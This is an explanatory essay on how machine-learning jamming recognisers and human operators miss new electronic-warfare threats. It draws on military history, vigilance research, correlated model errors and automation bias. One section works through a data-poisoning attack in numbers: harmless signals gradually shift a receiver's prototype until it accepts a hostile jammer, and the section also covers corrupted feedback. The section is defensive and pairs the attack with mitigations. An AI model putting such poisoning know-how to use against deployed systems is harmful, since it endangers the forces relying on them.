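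As with distance methods, the frozen layers may not distinguish a staircase from a smooth chirp. If they don't, no new last layer can tell the two apart, and the force must retrain the whole network on the ground.

### Learning during a mission

The goal of cognitive electronic warfare is to run the whole cycle during a mission, with little human supervision. Haigh's June 2026 lecture draws on the second edition of *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (2025), which she wrote with Julia Andrusenko. She argues that the learning must start from very little data, because "Rare modes may be lethal before we have multiple observations."

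Her point shows a limit of every method above. A force may lose several aircraft while collecting five good examples of a missile radar's reserve mode. Learning from a single example helps the first aircraft only if it survives long enough to use what it learned, and helps the others only if the first aircraft sends them the recording or the updated model before it is shot down. GPS jamming usually leaves more time to learn. A receiver may have minutes of inertial navigation in which to collect examples, though a glide bomb near the end of its flight may have only seconds.

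In Haigh's account, a cognitive system assesses the situation, picks a response, predicts its effect and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two disagree, it revises its estimates and plans again. A receiver facing the staircase jammer might start with the chirp filter, since its classifier labels the signal a chirp with high confidence. When the satellites fail to reappear, the system lowers its estimate of how well that filter works and tries another.

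Trying every response would take too long, so the system has to estimate the effect of those it hasn't tried. Haigh illustrates this with six radio environments and ten options (doing nothing or using one of nine countermeasures). The system has measured only some of the 60 combinations and estimates the rest from observable features of the environment. Because these estimates generalise from past cases, they can be wrong for a jammer that looks like an old one but responds differently.

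Haigh recommends building scientific principles and engineering knowledge into the model, particularly when data are scarce or conditions change. Receiver designers know that a notch filter can't remove a signal that fills the whole band. The model should include that knowledge so that the system doesn't have to lose its position to learn it.

### What DARPA has demonstrated

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded two early programmes of this kind. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which began in 2010, targeted enemy radio links. Its developers wanted a system that could characterise an unknown radio in the field, design a jamming signal for it, and judge from the radio's behaviour whether the jamming had worked. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), which began in 2012, was intended to give aircraft the same ability against unfamiliar radars.

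BAE Systems, an ARC contractor, announced in 2016 that its system had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, where the threat can react to the jamming and the system can respond in turn. This is more realistic than labelling stored recordings. But the announcement gave no success rate or learning time, and outsiders can't tell how different the test threats were from those the developers had used. Public accounts of BLADE mostly describe its design and goals, so they provide even less evidence of how quickly a system can learn a new threat in combat.

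Both programmes were about attacking enemy equipment. A jammer has to infer from outside whether it has disrupted an enemy radio or radar, and the enemy can fake the signs of disruption. Judging success is easier for a GPS receiver, which can detect within seconds whether a filter has restored the satellite signals.

### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

Learning in the field conflicts with the usual way of approving military equipment, in which testers examine a fixed system and a commander relies on their results. After an update in flight, the aircraft carries a model that nobody has tested. That model may be far worse than the old one, as happened after ordinary retraining in the motorway experiment.

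The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work as intended in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". After a system is changed, testers must check that its "critical safety features" still work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that changes made through machine learning also require new testing.

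Taken literally, this rules out a weapon that changes its own targeting model mid-flight. But the directive doesn't cover every learned system. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes a drone that navigates past jamming and then picks its own target, but not a roadside jamming monitor.

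The rules may also be changing. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of December 2026, public reporting doesn't establish whether a new text has taken effect, and the latest confirmed version is the one that took effect on 25 January 2023.

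Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a revision that shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. CSIS welcomes the regular revisions and argues that caution also has a downside, because Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. It proposes experimenting now in American training and exercises.

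Both arguments apply to jamming. If a force takes three months to approve an update, its drones may keep crashing in the meantime. If it skips testing, an update that fixes one filter may stop the drones from recognizing five older jammers. How much a force should test an update depends on what the component controls. Choosing the wrong filter may make a drone lose track of its position, while choosing the wrong target can kill people the operator never meant to attack.

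### Teaching a receiver the wrong lesson

An enemy can exploit what a model hasn't learned. If the model keeps learning from the signals it receives, the enemy can also choose some of its training data, an attack known as data poisoning.

Suppose a receiver accepts a signal as a chirp if it lies within 2 units of the chirp prototype, and then moves the prototype a tenth of the way towards the signal. An enemy transmits a series of harmless signals, each 1.9 units from the current prototype in the direction of the staircase, which starts 4 units away. No single signal looks alarming, because each is within the limit, but each shifts the prototype by 0.19 units. After 11 signals the prototype is only 1.91 units from the staircase, so the receiver will accept the staircase as a chirp. The spoofer that gradually drags an inertial estimate off course exploits the same weakness.

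An enemy could also corrupt the feedback by switching a jammer off whenever a drone tries a useless filter. The drone's software may then rate that filter as effective. This is difficult to do deliberately, because the enemy would have to guess from outside which filter was running, but a jammer that switches off at random could cause the same error by accident.

Sharing updates spreads errors as well as knowledge. Gaikwad and colleagues assume that most of their stations are neither faulty nor malicious, and recommend added safeguards where that isn't true. But one such safeguard, a fault-tolerant way of combining the stations' updates, scored an F1 of only 0.01 on the motorway data, though it scored 0.96 in a small indoor setting. One possible reason for the low score is that a station that has just learned a new jammer sends an unusual update, much as a faulty station would.

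A force can limit the damage by keeping the tested model on board and restoring it if the updated one does worse. It can also let the system learn only which of several tested filters to use. A poisoned receiver might then use a poor filter, but not an untested one. That protection is weaker for a network that recognises targets, because even a network limited to tested labels can apply one to the wrong vehicle.

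### Testing how a system learns

To address the assurance problem, Haigh proposes testing the learning process as well as the finished model. She would evaluate, among other things, how much data the system needs, how fast it learns, how well it copes with surprise, how it performs over time and whether it can judge its own confidence.

For a jamming recogniser, testers could hold back one known jammer, give the system one recording of it, then two, then five, and measure after each update how often it chose the right filter. They would also retest every older jammer. If A_before and A_after are the accuracies on the old jammers, the amount forgotten is:

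$$\Delta = A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}$$

The force might approve a learning process that reaches 90 per cent accuracy on the held-back jammer after three recordings and never loses more than one percentage point of accuracy on jammers learned earlier. Testers would repeat the test with wrong labels, faint signals and deliberately poisoned data. During a mission, the system could run part of this check, trying each update on a few hundred stored recordings before using it.

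This approach is sensible, but testers can only try a sample of the possible histories. A system could meet any five of 30 new jammers, in any order, which gives more than 17 million sequences even before testers vary the strength of the signals. If 100 random sequences cause no serious failure, then by the rule of three the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 per cent, and only for sequences like those in the sample. An enemy who understands the learning rule can search for a bad sequence, just as they can search for a waveform that fools a fixed model.

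A fleet of 50 drones that learn separately can also end up with 50 different models after a week, so a fault found in one may not exist in the others. Investigators would need a log of every update and the signals that led to it, and that log may be lost if the drone goes down over enemy territory.

Haigh says most existing tools are for developing a model, not for what happens after deployment. Better tools would make the tests faster and cheaper. But testers still wouldn't have the enemy's reserve modes, so they would have to estimate how a system learns unknown jammers by watching it learn ones they already have.

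## How human operators miss a new threat

Military instructors, like engineers training a model, can only prepare people for threats that somebody has met or imagined. Three cases show how skilled people coped with threats they had not been prepared for. In 1943 the German navy settled on wrong explanations for its U-boat losses, and German air defences could not counter a trick that German scientists had already tested. In 1973 Israeli pilots faced a missile whose guidance signals their warning receivers reportedly could not detect.

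### The U-boats and the Metox receiver

U-boats travelled on the surface much of the time, where aircraft could find them by radar. The first Allied radars used for this had a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. The Germans captured one in spring 1942 and soon fitted their boats with Metox, a receiver that covered wavelengths from 60 to 265 centimetres. *German Search Receivers and Radar*, a chapter of a US Navy intelligence history, puts the receiver's range at about six miles. A crew that heard a signal could dive before the aircraft arrived, and in late 1942 this worked well.

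In February and March 1943 Allied aircraft began using radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Metox couldn't pick it up, so U-boats had no warning of attacks at night. According to a war diary entry of 23 March, which Weapons and Warfare reproduces, U-boat command could not tell whether the Allies had better location equipment or more suitable aircraft.

The navy already had a strong clue. In late February its head of ordnance reported that a captured British aircraft contained a radio device that worked at a wavelength of 5.7 centimetres, and that German receivers picked up nothing below 20 centimetres. Ghost Bombers, a history website that quotes the report, adds that Admiral Karl Dönitz, the navy's commander, mentioned two recent losses that radar might explain. Even so, German experts spent the next six months pursuing other explanations.

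| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar signals too high-pitched to hear in headphones | A visual indicator detected some aircraft in the Mediterranean | More visual indicators on Metox |
| Infrared detectors | Crews saw a dull red glow from attacking aircraft | Special paint to absorb infrared |
| Very brief radar transmissions | Attacks came without a warning from Metox | A new receiver, Wanz G1 |
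| Emissions from Metox itself | Tests showed that it radiated strongly | A ban on Metox |

The visual indicator seemed to work because some aircraft in the Mediterranean happened to use inaudible signals, and this misled the experts for about two months.

The theory that Allied aircraft were homing on Metox's emissions was also reasonable. The Allies had looked into doing this, but gave up because it was too difficult from an aircraft. Ghost Bombers recounts that a prisoner's false story then seemed to confirm the suspicion. By 12 August the German navy had told U-boats to stop using Metox, and commanders had to remove an essential part and lock it away.

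Evidence against the theory soon followed. The new receiver, Wanz G1, emitted about a twenty-fifth as much power as Metox. Because a signal weakens with the square of distance, an aircraft would have had to come five times closer to detect it. If emissions had been guiding the attacks, losses should have fallen sharply among boats with the new receiver, but the sinkings continued.

By September U-boat command knew that the Allies were using centimetre radar. It still feared emissions from its own receivers, and on 5 November it told crews not to use Wanz G1 either, because nobody had established that the set gave off none. The first receiver for the right wavelengths, Naxos, had too short a range to be much use until a better antenna arrived in February 1944. After the ordnance chief's report, the navy took about seven months to reach the right explanation and another five to get a useful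 detector working.

The ordnance report contradicts the US Navy history, which describes the Germans as completely unaware of the cause in spring 1943. The history relies heavily on decrypted radio messages, which showed what the command told its boats but not everything officers discussed ashore.

### Foil over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of aluminium strips, codenamed Window. The strips were about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of Germany's Würzburg radars, so they reflected their signals strongly. TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told* reports that each of the 791 bombers dropped one bundle a minute, and that each bundle produced an echo for about 15 minutes. If all the bombers were dropping strips at once, the radars would have faced nearly 12,000 false echoes (791 × 15), or 15 for every real one.

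German scientists had tested the same idea in 1941 and called it Düppel, according to *Düppel considerations*. Each side held back for fear the other would copy it, as the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains. When the strips fell, German scientists knew exactly what they were, according to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*.

Recognising the foil did little to help the defenders that night. A British account in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* describes confusion among the guns, the searchlights and the night-fighter controllers. The strips also interfered with the fighters' own radar. Britain lost 12 of the 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, according to RallyPoint's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*.

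There was a physical difference between the foil and the bombers that engineers could have used. An object moving towards a radar at speed v shifts the frequency of its echo by:

$$\Delta f=\frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

At the Würzburg radar's wavelength of about 53 centimetres, a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second shifts the echo by about 380 hertz. Foil drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second shifts it by only 38 hertz. After the Hamburg raids, German engineers added circuits that used this difference, with partial success. They could have started two years earlier, but Germany kept the subject strictly secret. As far as the Germans knew, this kept the idea from the British, but it also prevented radar crews from practising against foil.

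### The SA-6 in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, protected by dense Soviet-made air defences. These included the SA-6, a mobile surface-to-air missile that had never been used in combat. The two countries had acquired 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975). Israel could jam the older SA-2 and SA-3 but had no equipment to jam the SA-6.

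A post on the flight-simulation forum SimHQ gives the usual explanation for why pilots had so little warning. The SA-6's radar reportedly transmitted outside the band that Israeli warning receivers covered, and too little was known about its frequencies before the war. A forum post is weak evidence, but most Skyhawk attack aircraft would have had no warning anyway, because Israel had too few receivers. According to Doyle's *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF*, Israel had only 30 receivers for its Skyhawks, and 230 Skyhawks on 7 October, so at most about one in eight could have carried one.

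Israel had faced a similar problem in earlier fighting over the Suez Canal. *Time* reported that SA-2 missiles had shot down three Phantom fighters in three weeks after the missile operators switched to new frequencies. The pilots wrongly assumed that their equipment would divert the missiles, so they did not evade them in time.

In 1973 the Americans offered a jamming setting meant to distract the SA-6's seeker. The Israelis declined to try the untested setting in combat because they feared the missile would home on the jammer. Even after the war, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, told American visitors that he had "no good answer now to the SA-6".

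On 7 October Israel lost 7 Phantoms in 187 sorties and 10 Skyhawks in 278. Between 15 and 19 October it lost only 2 Phantoms in 890 sorties. Pilots had changed their tactics by then, but Israeli ground forces had also destroyed some of the missile sites, so the improvement was not due to learning alone. Above 10,000 feet, pilots had enough warning of an SA-6 launch to take evasive action, probably because they could see the missile coming. Their bombing was much less accurate from that height.

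The SA-6's share of the damage is unclear. The CIA attributes 40 of Israel's 109 aircraft losses to the SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 together, and 31 to anti-aircraft guns. Some of those guns probably hit aircraft that were flying low to avoid missiles. Israel lost fewer aircraft per sortie than in the 1967 war, but largely because pilots avoided the best-defended areas or bombed from higher up, so the missiles protected Arab troops even when they didn't hit any aircraft.

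The U-boat crews' problem began like the Israeli pilots', with receivers that didn't cover the new signal. But the German navy then drew the wrong conclusion from a silent receiver, which kept it from building a better one. At Hamburg the radars showed plenty of echoes and scientists understood them, but no countermeasure was ready. Telling crews to watch more carefully would have helped little in any of the three cases.

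### Missing what is rare

Historical records rarely show how many threats operators missed and how many they caught, but experimenters can count both. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among overlapping everyday objects in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

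Some of this increase is a sensible response to rarity. Suppose each picture gives the viewer a single impression of how tool-like it is. Impressions from pictures with and without a tool follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. To make the fewest errors overall, the viewer should answer "tool" only when the impression exceeds:

$$c=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

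Here p is the share of pictures that contain a tool, and c is measured from the centre of the no-tool curve. A viewer who follows this rule and misses 7 per cent of tools when p is one half has a d of about 2.95. When p is 1 per cent, the same viewer should require much stronger evidence before answering "tool", and would miss about 53 per cent of tools. By this rough standard, the people in the experiment answered "tool" too readily.

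Minimising the number of errors is often the wrong goal in war, because missing a missile is far worse than raising a false alarm. People can partly take this difference into account. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets turn up in well below 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

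People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them raised detection. That remedy interrupted the normal work with bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

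Operators' attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, keeping people's attention on the screen will help more than changing the rewards or the instructions.

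The classic work on fading vigilance began when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting U-boats missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in small steps and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

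The people in these experiments knew what they were looking for, so the miss rates apply best to rare but familiar threats. An operator facing the staircase jammer has no description of it.

### Looking straight at the unexpected

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists scrolled through chest scans looking for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan also contained something they had no reason to expect, a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

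Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. A person focused on one task can fail to notice something else in plain view. The radiologists were searching for small pale spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. An operator looking for sloping lines in a spectrogram could overlook a strange texture in the same way.

Radiologists can also miss an abnormality that, unlike the gorilla, has medical meaning. In *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), 50 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Two-thirds missed the mass, and experience did not predict who would miss it. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists were told to look for a wider range of abnormalities, and only 3 per cent missed it.

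The follow-up suggests a simple remedy, which is to make looking for "anything odd" part of a military operator's task. This may work less well for jamming than for radiology, because every radiologist has learned to recognise a breast mass as odd, while an operator may not recognise a new jamming waveform. An operator who reports every unfamiliar smudge will also soon produce more reports than analysts can examine.

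### Pilots and unexpected events

A pilot has to watch many displays as well as the view outside. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 studies of whether pilots in realistic simulators noticed an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway. They used the results to test a model of what pilots notice. In the model, an event attracts more attention if it stands out, if the pilot expects something in that place, if the information there is valuable and if looking there takes less effort.

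The model's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the actual miss rates, accounting for about half the variation. A small jamming-warning light at the edge of the panel that has come on twice in a year would score poorly on three of the four factors. Moving it to the centre and adding a sound would help operators notice it, provided the equipment detects the jammer.

Operators who notice an event may still respond to it poorly. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well that came up in the form familiar from training, but when the same emergencies appeared unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. Rehearsing one version of a threat may therefore prepare a crew poorly even for a known threat in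 a new setting. These results are somewhat optimistic, because pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

### Recognition by likeness

Experts under time pressure rarely list options and compare them. Gary Klein and colleagues found this in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires. A commander typically recognised the fire as a familiar kind, which suggested what to expect and what to do. He then imagined carrying out the action and, if he saw no problem, gave the order. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions.

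The method is fast and usually works, but it can fail when a new threat resembles an old situation. To a U-boat commander, a silent Metox had always meant that no radar was nearby. On 30 May 1943 the commander of U-196 reported that aircraft had flown at his boat twice in darkness "without radar". But the attacks were evidence of radar, since aircraft had found a small boat on a dark ocean.

Klein's account also explains how experts discover that they are wrong. An expert who recognises a situation expects certain events to follow, and has a reason to look again when they don't. This check is weakest when the wrong explanation predicts much the same events as the right one. For example, a U-boat crew would come under accurate night attack whether the aircraft found them by centimetre radar, infrared or emissions from the boat's own Metox receiver.

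### People who noticed

Almost three months before the report from U-196, Werner Hartenstein, the commander of U-156, drew a different conclusion. His receiver had also detected nothing, but he trusted the pattern of the attacks more. On 7 March 1943 he sent a message: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." He added that the attacks were very accurate and that the aircraft had used no searchlight. An American aircraft sank his boat the next day, and the experts ashore pursued their other theories for another six months.

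British intelligence did better with German bombing beams, partly because Winston Churchill insisted on a test. R. V. Jones, a physicist on the Air Staff, told the story in a 1947 lecture that the CIA later reprinted as *Scientific Intelligence*. By June 1940 he had concluded from scattered clues that German bombers would find their targets at night by flying along radio beams. An expert on radio waves said this was impossible because the beams would not bend far enough round the Earth. A flight to look for the beams was nearly cancelled because of this objection, but Churchill ordered it to go ahead. On 21 June the aircraft found the beams where Jones had predicted.

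Jones's group also anticipated a threat in the strict sense. An anonymous informant had described German experiments with measuring a bomber's distance from a transmitter. Jones guessed that the next beam system would use this method, which gave Britain several months to prepare. The first time the Germans relied on that system to mark targets, they found it jammed. Jones admits that luck helped, and he was praising his own profession, but he also describes a failure. The British knew the right frequencies for another beam system, but a technical error made their jamming ineffective for most of the autumn.

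Operators in the field can adapt within days if they can see what is attacking them. In 1973 Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with the Sagger, a missile that a soldier steers by wire until it hits. Israeli crews began assigning one tank in each formation to watch for launches and warn the others. They also found that firing at the launch point could distract the soldier steering the missile. According to the CIA, new tactics made the threat manageable within four or five days.

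Operators sometimes sense a difference before they can say what it is. Klein describes one case in *Sources of Power* (1998). In February 1991 Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar blip leaving the coast of Kuwait. American attack aircraft had been returning along the same route, and the blip was about the same size and speed as theirs. Riley felt almost at once that it was a missile. The ship shot it down, and it proved to be an Iraqi Silkworm.

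Riley thought the blip had been accelerating, but the recordings showed no sign of it. Klein suggests that the missile was flying lower than the aircraft usually did, so echoes from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared farther from the coast. Riley had seen enough normal flights to notice the difference without working it out. The explanation is plausible, but Klein reached it after the event, and nobody can rerun the encounter to test it.

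Stories like this also overstate how reliable hunches are, because people retell the ones in which the hunch was right. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes became convinced that an approaching aircraft was an Iranian fighter descending to attack. It was an airliner, and the ship's data showed it climbing. The crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

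## How the machine's failure differs from the human's

An experienced operator would sometimes catch a new jammer that a model misses, but people also miss things they don't expect. U-boat crews who relied on the Metox radar detector were surprised by a new radar for months, and trained radiologists overlooked a picture of a gorilla inserted into lung scans. Whether an operator would do better than the model depends partly on what evidence the operator has. Someone who sees only the label "chirp" on a screen has less evidence than the model had.

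### What each can draw on

A closed-set classifier cannot output "unknown", and may give a wrong label a score of 98 per cent. Engineers can add an "unknown" output, but the open-set systems described earlier still accepted many unseen signals as known. People can already admit ignorance, as Werner Hartenstein of U-156 did when he reported a new kind of radar, but they often don't. The commander of U-196, for example, reported attacks "without radar".

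An operator may need only one sentence, such as "it climbs across the band in steps", to recognise the staircase jammer, whereas few-shot learning needs at least one recording. This comparison slightly overstates the operator's advantage, because the sentence is useful only to someone who has spent years looking at spectrograms. A general-purpose model can also use a written description, though the small models used to detect radio bursts missed most of the real bursts.

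The recogniser in a receiver uses only the inputs its designers connected to it. An operator can also use an intelligence report, a colleague's warning or knowledge of what a filter can physically remove. Engineers can build the physics into a model, and a general-purpose model could read the report, but someone has to arrange this beforehand. The operator's advantage also disappears if jamming cuts the link that would carry the warning.

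A recogniser can label a recording in a fraction of a second, while a person needs seconds, and a receiver that waits for the person may lose its satellites. Machines also don't tire. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, quotes a general who described air defence work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

If the recording from a failure was saved, engineers can run it through the same model again, changing one feature at a time to see when the label changes. This can show what triggered the error, but not necessarily why training produced that response. The National Academies note that when a system is adapted from a large base model, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the base model, the adaptation or the interaction between them. People can give reasons for what they did, but nobody can rerun their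 decision, and the reasons may be wrong, as Michael Riley's apparently were on HMS Gloucester.

### One hundred aircraft with the same model

Suppose 100 aircraft carry the same model, and a new jammer has a 10 per cent chance of fooling it. If all the aircraft receive nearly the same signal, the model labels it the same way on every one. There is then a 10 per cent chance that all 100 aircraft fail and a 90 per cent chance that none do, although the average number of failures is 10.

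Now suppose that 100 operators each miss the jammer 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another. On average 30 of them miss it, three times as many as with the model. But the chance that they all miss it is:

$$0.3^{100}\approx 5\times 10^{-53}$$

Among 100 independent operators, somebody will almost certainly notice the jammer and can warn the rest. The others still have to believe the warning, which is harder if operators also raise false alarms. If each operator reports something odd on 5 per cent of ordinary days, a commander will get about five reports a day when nothing is wrong. The commander could solve this by waiting for 20 reports, since the operators would almost never send that many by mistake and would send about 70 if there were a jammer.

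Real operators aren't independent, because they share training, doctrine and displays. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the jammer leaves no trace on the display they all use, in which case everyone misses it. If it does leave a trace, each operator misses it about 26 per cent of the time, so the overall miss rate is still 30 per cent:

$$0.05 + 0.95\times 0.263 \approx 0.30$$

The average is still 30 misses, but the chance that all 100 operators miss the jammer has risen from practically zero to 5 per cent, half the model's 10 per cent. Israeli pilots in 1973 were in roughly this position if, as reported, none of their warning receivers covered the SA-6's band.

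The model's failures may also be less uniform than in the example, since aircraft at different distances record the jammer differently. After the first failure, a shared model is easier to correct, because a single update can fix all 100 aircraft, whereas instructors have to teach every operator.

### Would a second model help?

A force could put a different model on half of its aircraft, but this protects against total failure only if the two models fail on different jammers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate design goal, so that developers choose models that are unlikely to all fail together, as well as accurate individually.

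Language models show how hard this can be. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of different models correlated on 50 forecasting questions. If N forecasters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Forecast errors from copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Errors from models in different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of those models were equivalent to 2.2. If two jamming recognisers each failed on 10 per cent of new jammers and their errors had a correlation of 0.40, both would fail on 4.6 per cent of new jammers, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

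*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among larger models and among models from the same company. But buying from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company.

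Jamming recognisers are much smaller than these models, so the exact correlations probably don't apply to them. But recordings of jammers are scarce, and two suppliers who train on the same few recordings may well produce models with the same gaps.

Variety also has a drawback if the second model is worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt several common objections to using one algorithm everywhere, but they find that variety is better for gathering information, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the alternatives. If the second model fails on 20 per cent of new jammers, equipping half the fleet with it raises the average number of failures from 10 to 15. But the chance of losing all 100 aircraft falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent if the models fail independently.

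### People and networks make different mistakes

A person might add more variety than a second network. To test this, we need to know how often two observers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with a statistic called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

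Here c_obs is the share of items on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of items (0.7² + 0.3²). If the observed share is 80 per cent, κ is about 0.52. A κ of zero means no more overlap than expected by chance.

The test pictures combined one object's shape with another's texture. Error consistency was 0.331 between people and 0.711 between two image networks of different design, but only about 0.07 between people and either network.

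If errors on new jammers overlapped to the same degree, a pair of one model and one operator would miss the fewest. The table is based on the assumptions that a model misses 10 per cent of new jammers, an operator misses 30 per cent, and neither sees the other's answer.

| Pair | Error consistency | Both miss the jammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models | 0.711 | 7.4% |
| Two operators | 0.331 | 16.0% |
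| One model and one operator | 0.07 | 4.2% |

The operator makes three times as many errors as the second model but is a more useful partner for the first model, because the operator's errors fall on different jammers from the first model's. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found a similar effect in practice, with suitable combinations of a person and a machine doing significantly better than any two machine classifiers.

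Networks have changed since 2020, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a wider range of image models, including some that also learn from text. These vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall, but no model's errors were as similar to people's as people's errors were to one another's. The study did not include the large general-purpose systems of 2026, which may behave differently.

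Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to fail on the same pictures when the distortion was mild, and a misleading detail often led several of them to the same wrong answer. Their errors varied more from person to person as the pictures became harder to recognise. If the same is true of jamming, a group of operators is more likely to be fooled together by a jammer that looks almost familiar than by a very strange one.

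### Accepting the machine's answer

The operator in the table works independently of the model. An operator who supervises a model usually sees its answer first and may simply accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

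In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from three visible features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

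In the easier rounds, where participants could check the features for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

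The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment also covers practice scores, but it can't fully separate the effect of military training from other differences between the groups.

By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That probably overstates their aversion to AI advice, because the count seems to cover nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which participants had no need to switch because their first answer was already right.

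Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible for familiar aircraft, but it could mislead someone facing a new jammer, because the tests would have used older ones. A long record of success creates the same risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

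Another military study found aversion to AI instead. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of an AI targeting aid. Its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily on a human analyst's advice than on the AI's, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers, who warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

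How willing people are to approve a strike is also a different measure from how well they catch wrong targets. An explanation that makes people trust a system more helps only if the system is right.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its computer classified aircraft and missiles using criteria that engineers had programmed, not criteria learned from data, but its operators faced the same problem as anyone who supervises a learned classifier.

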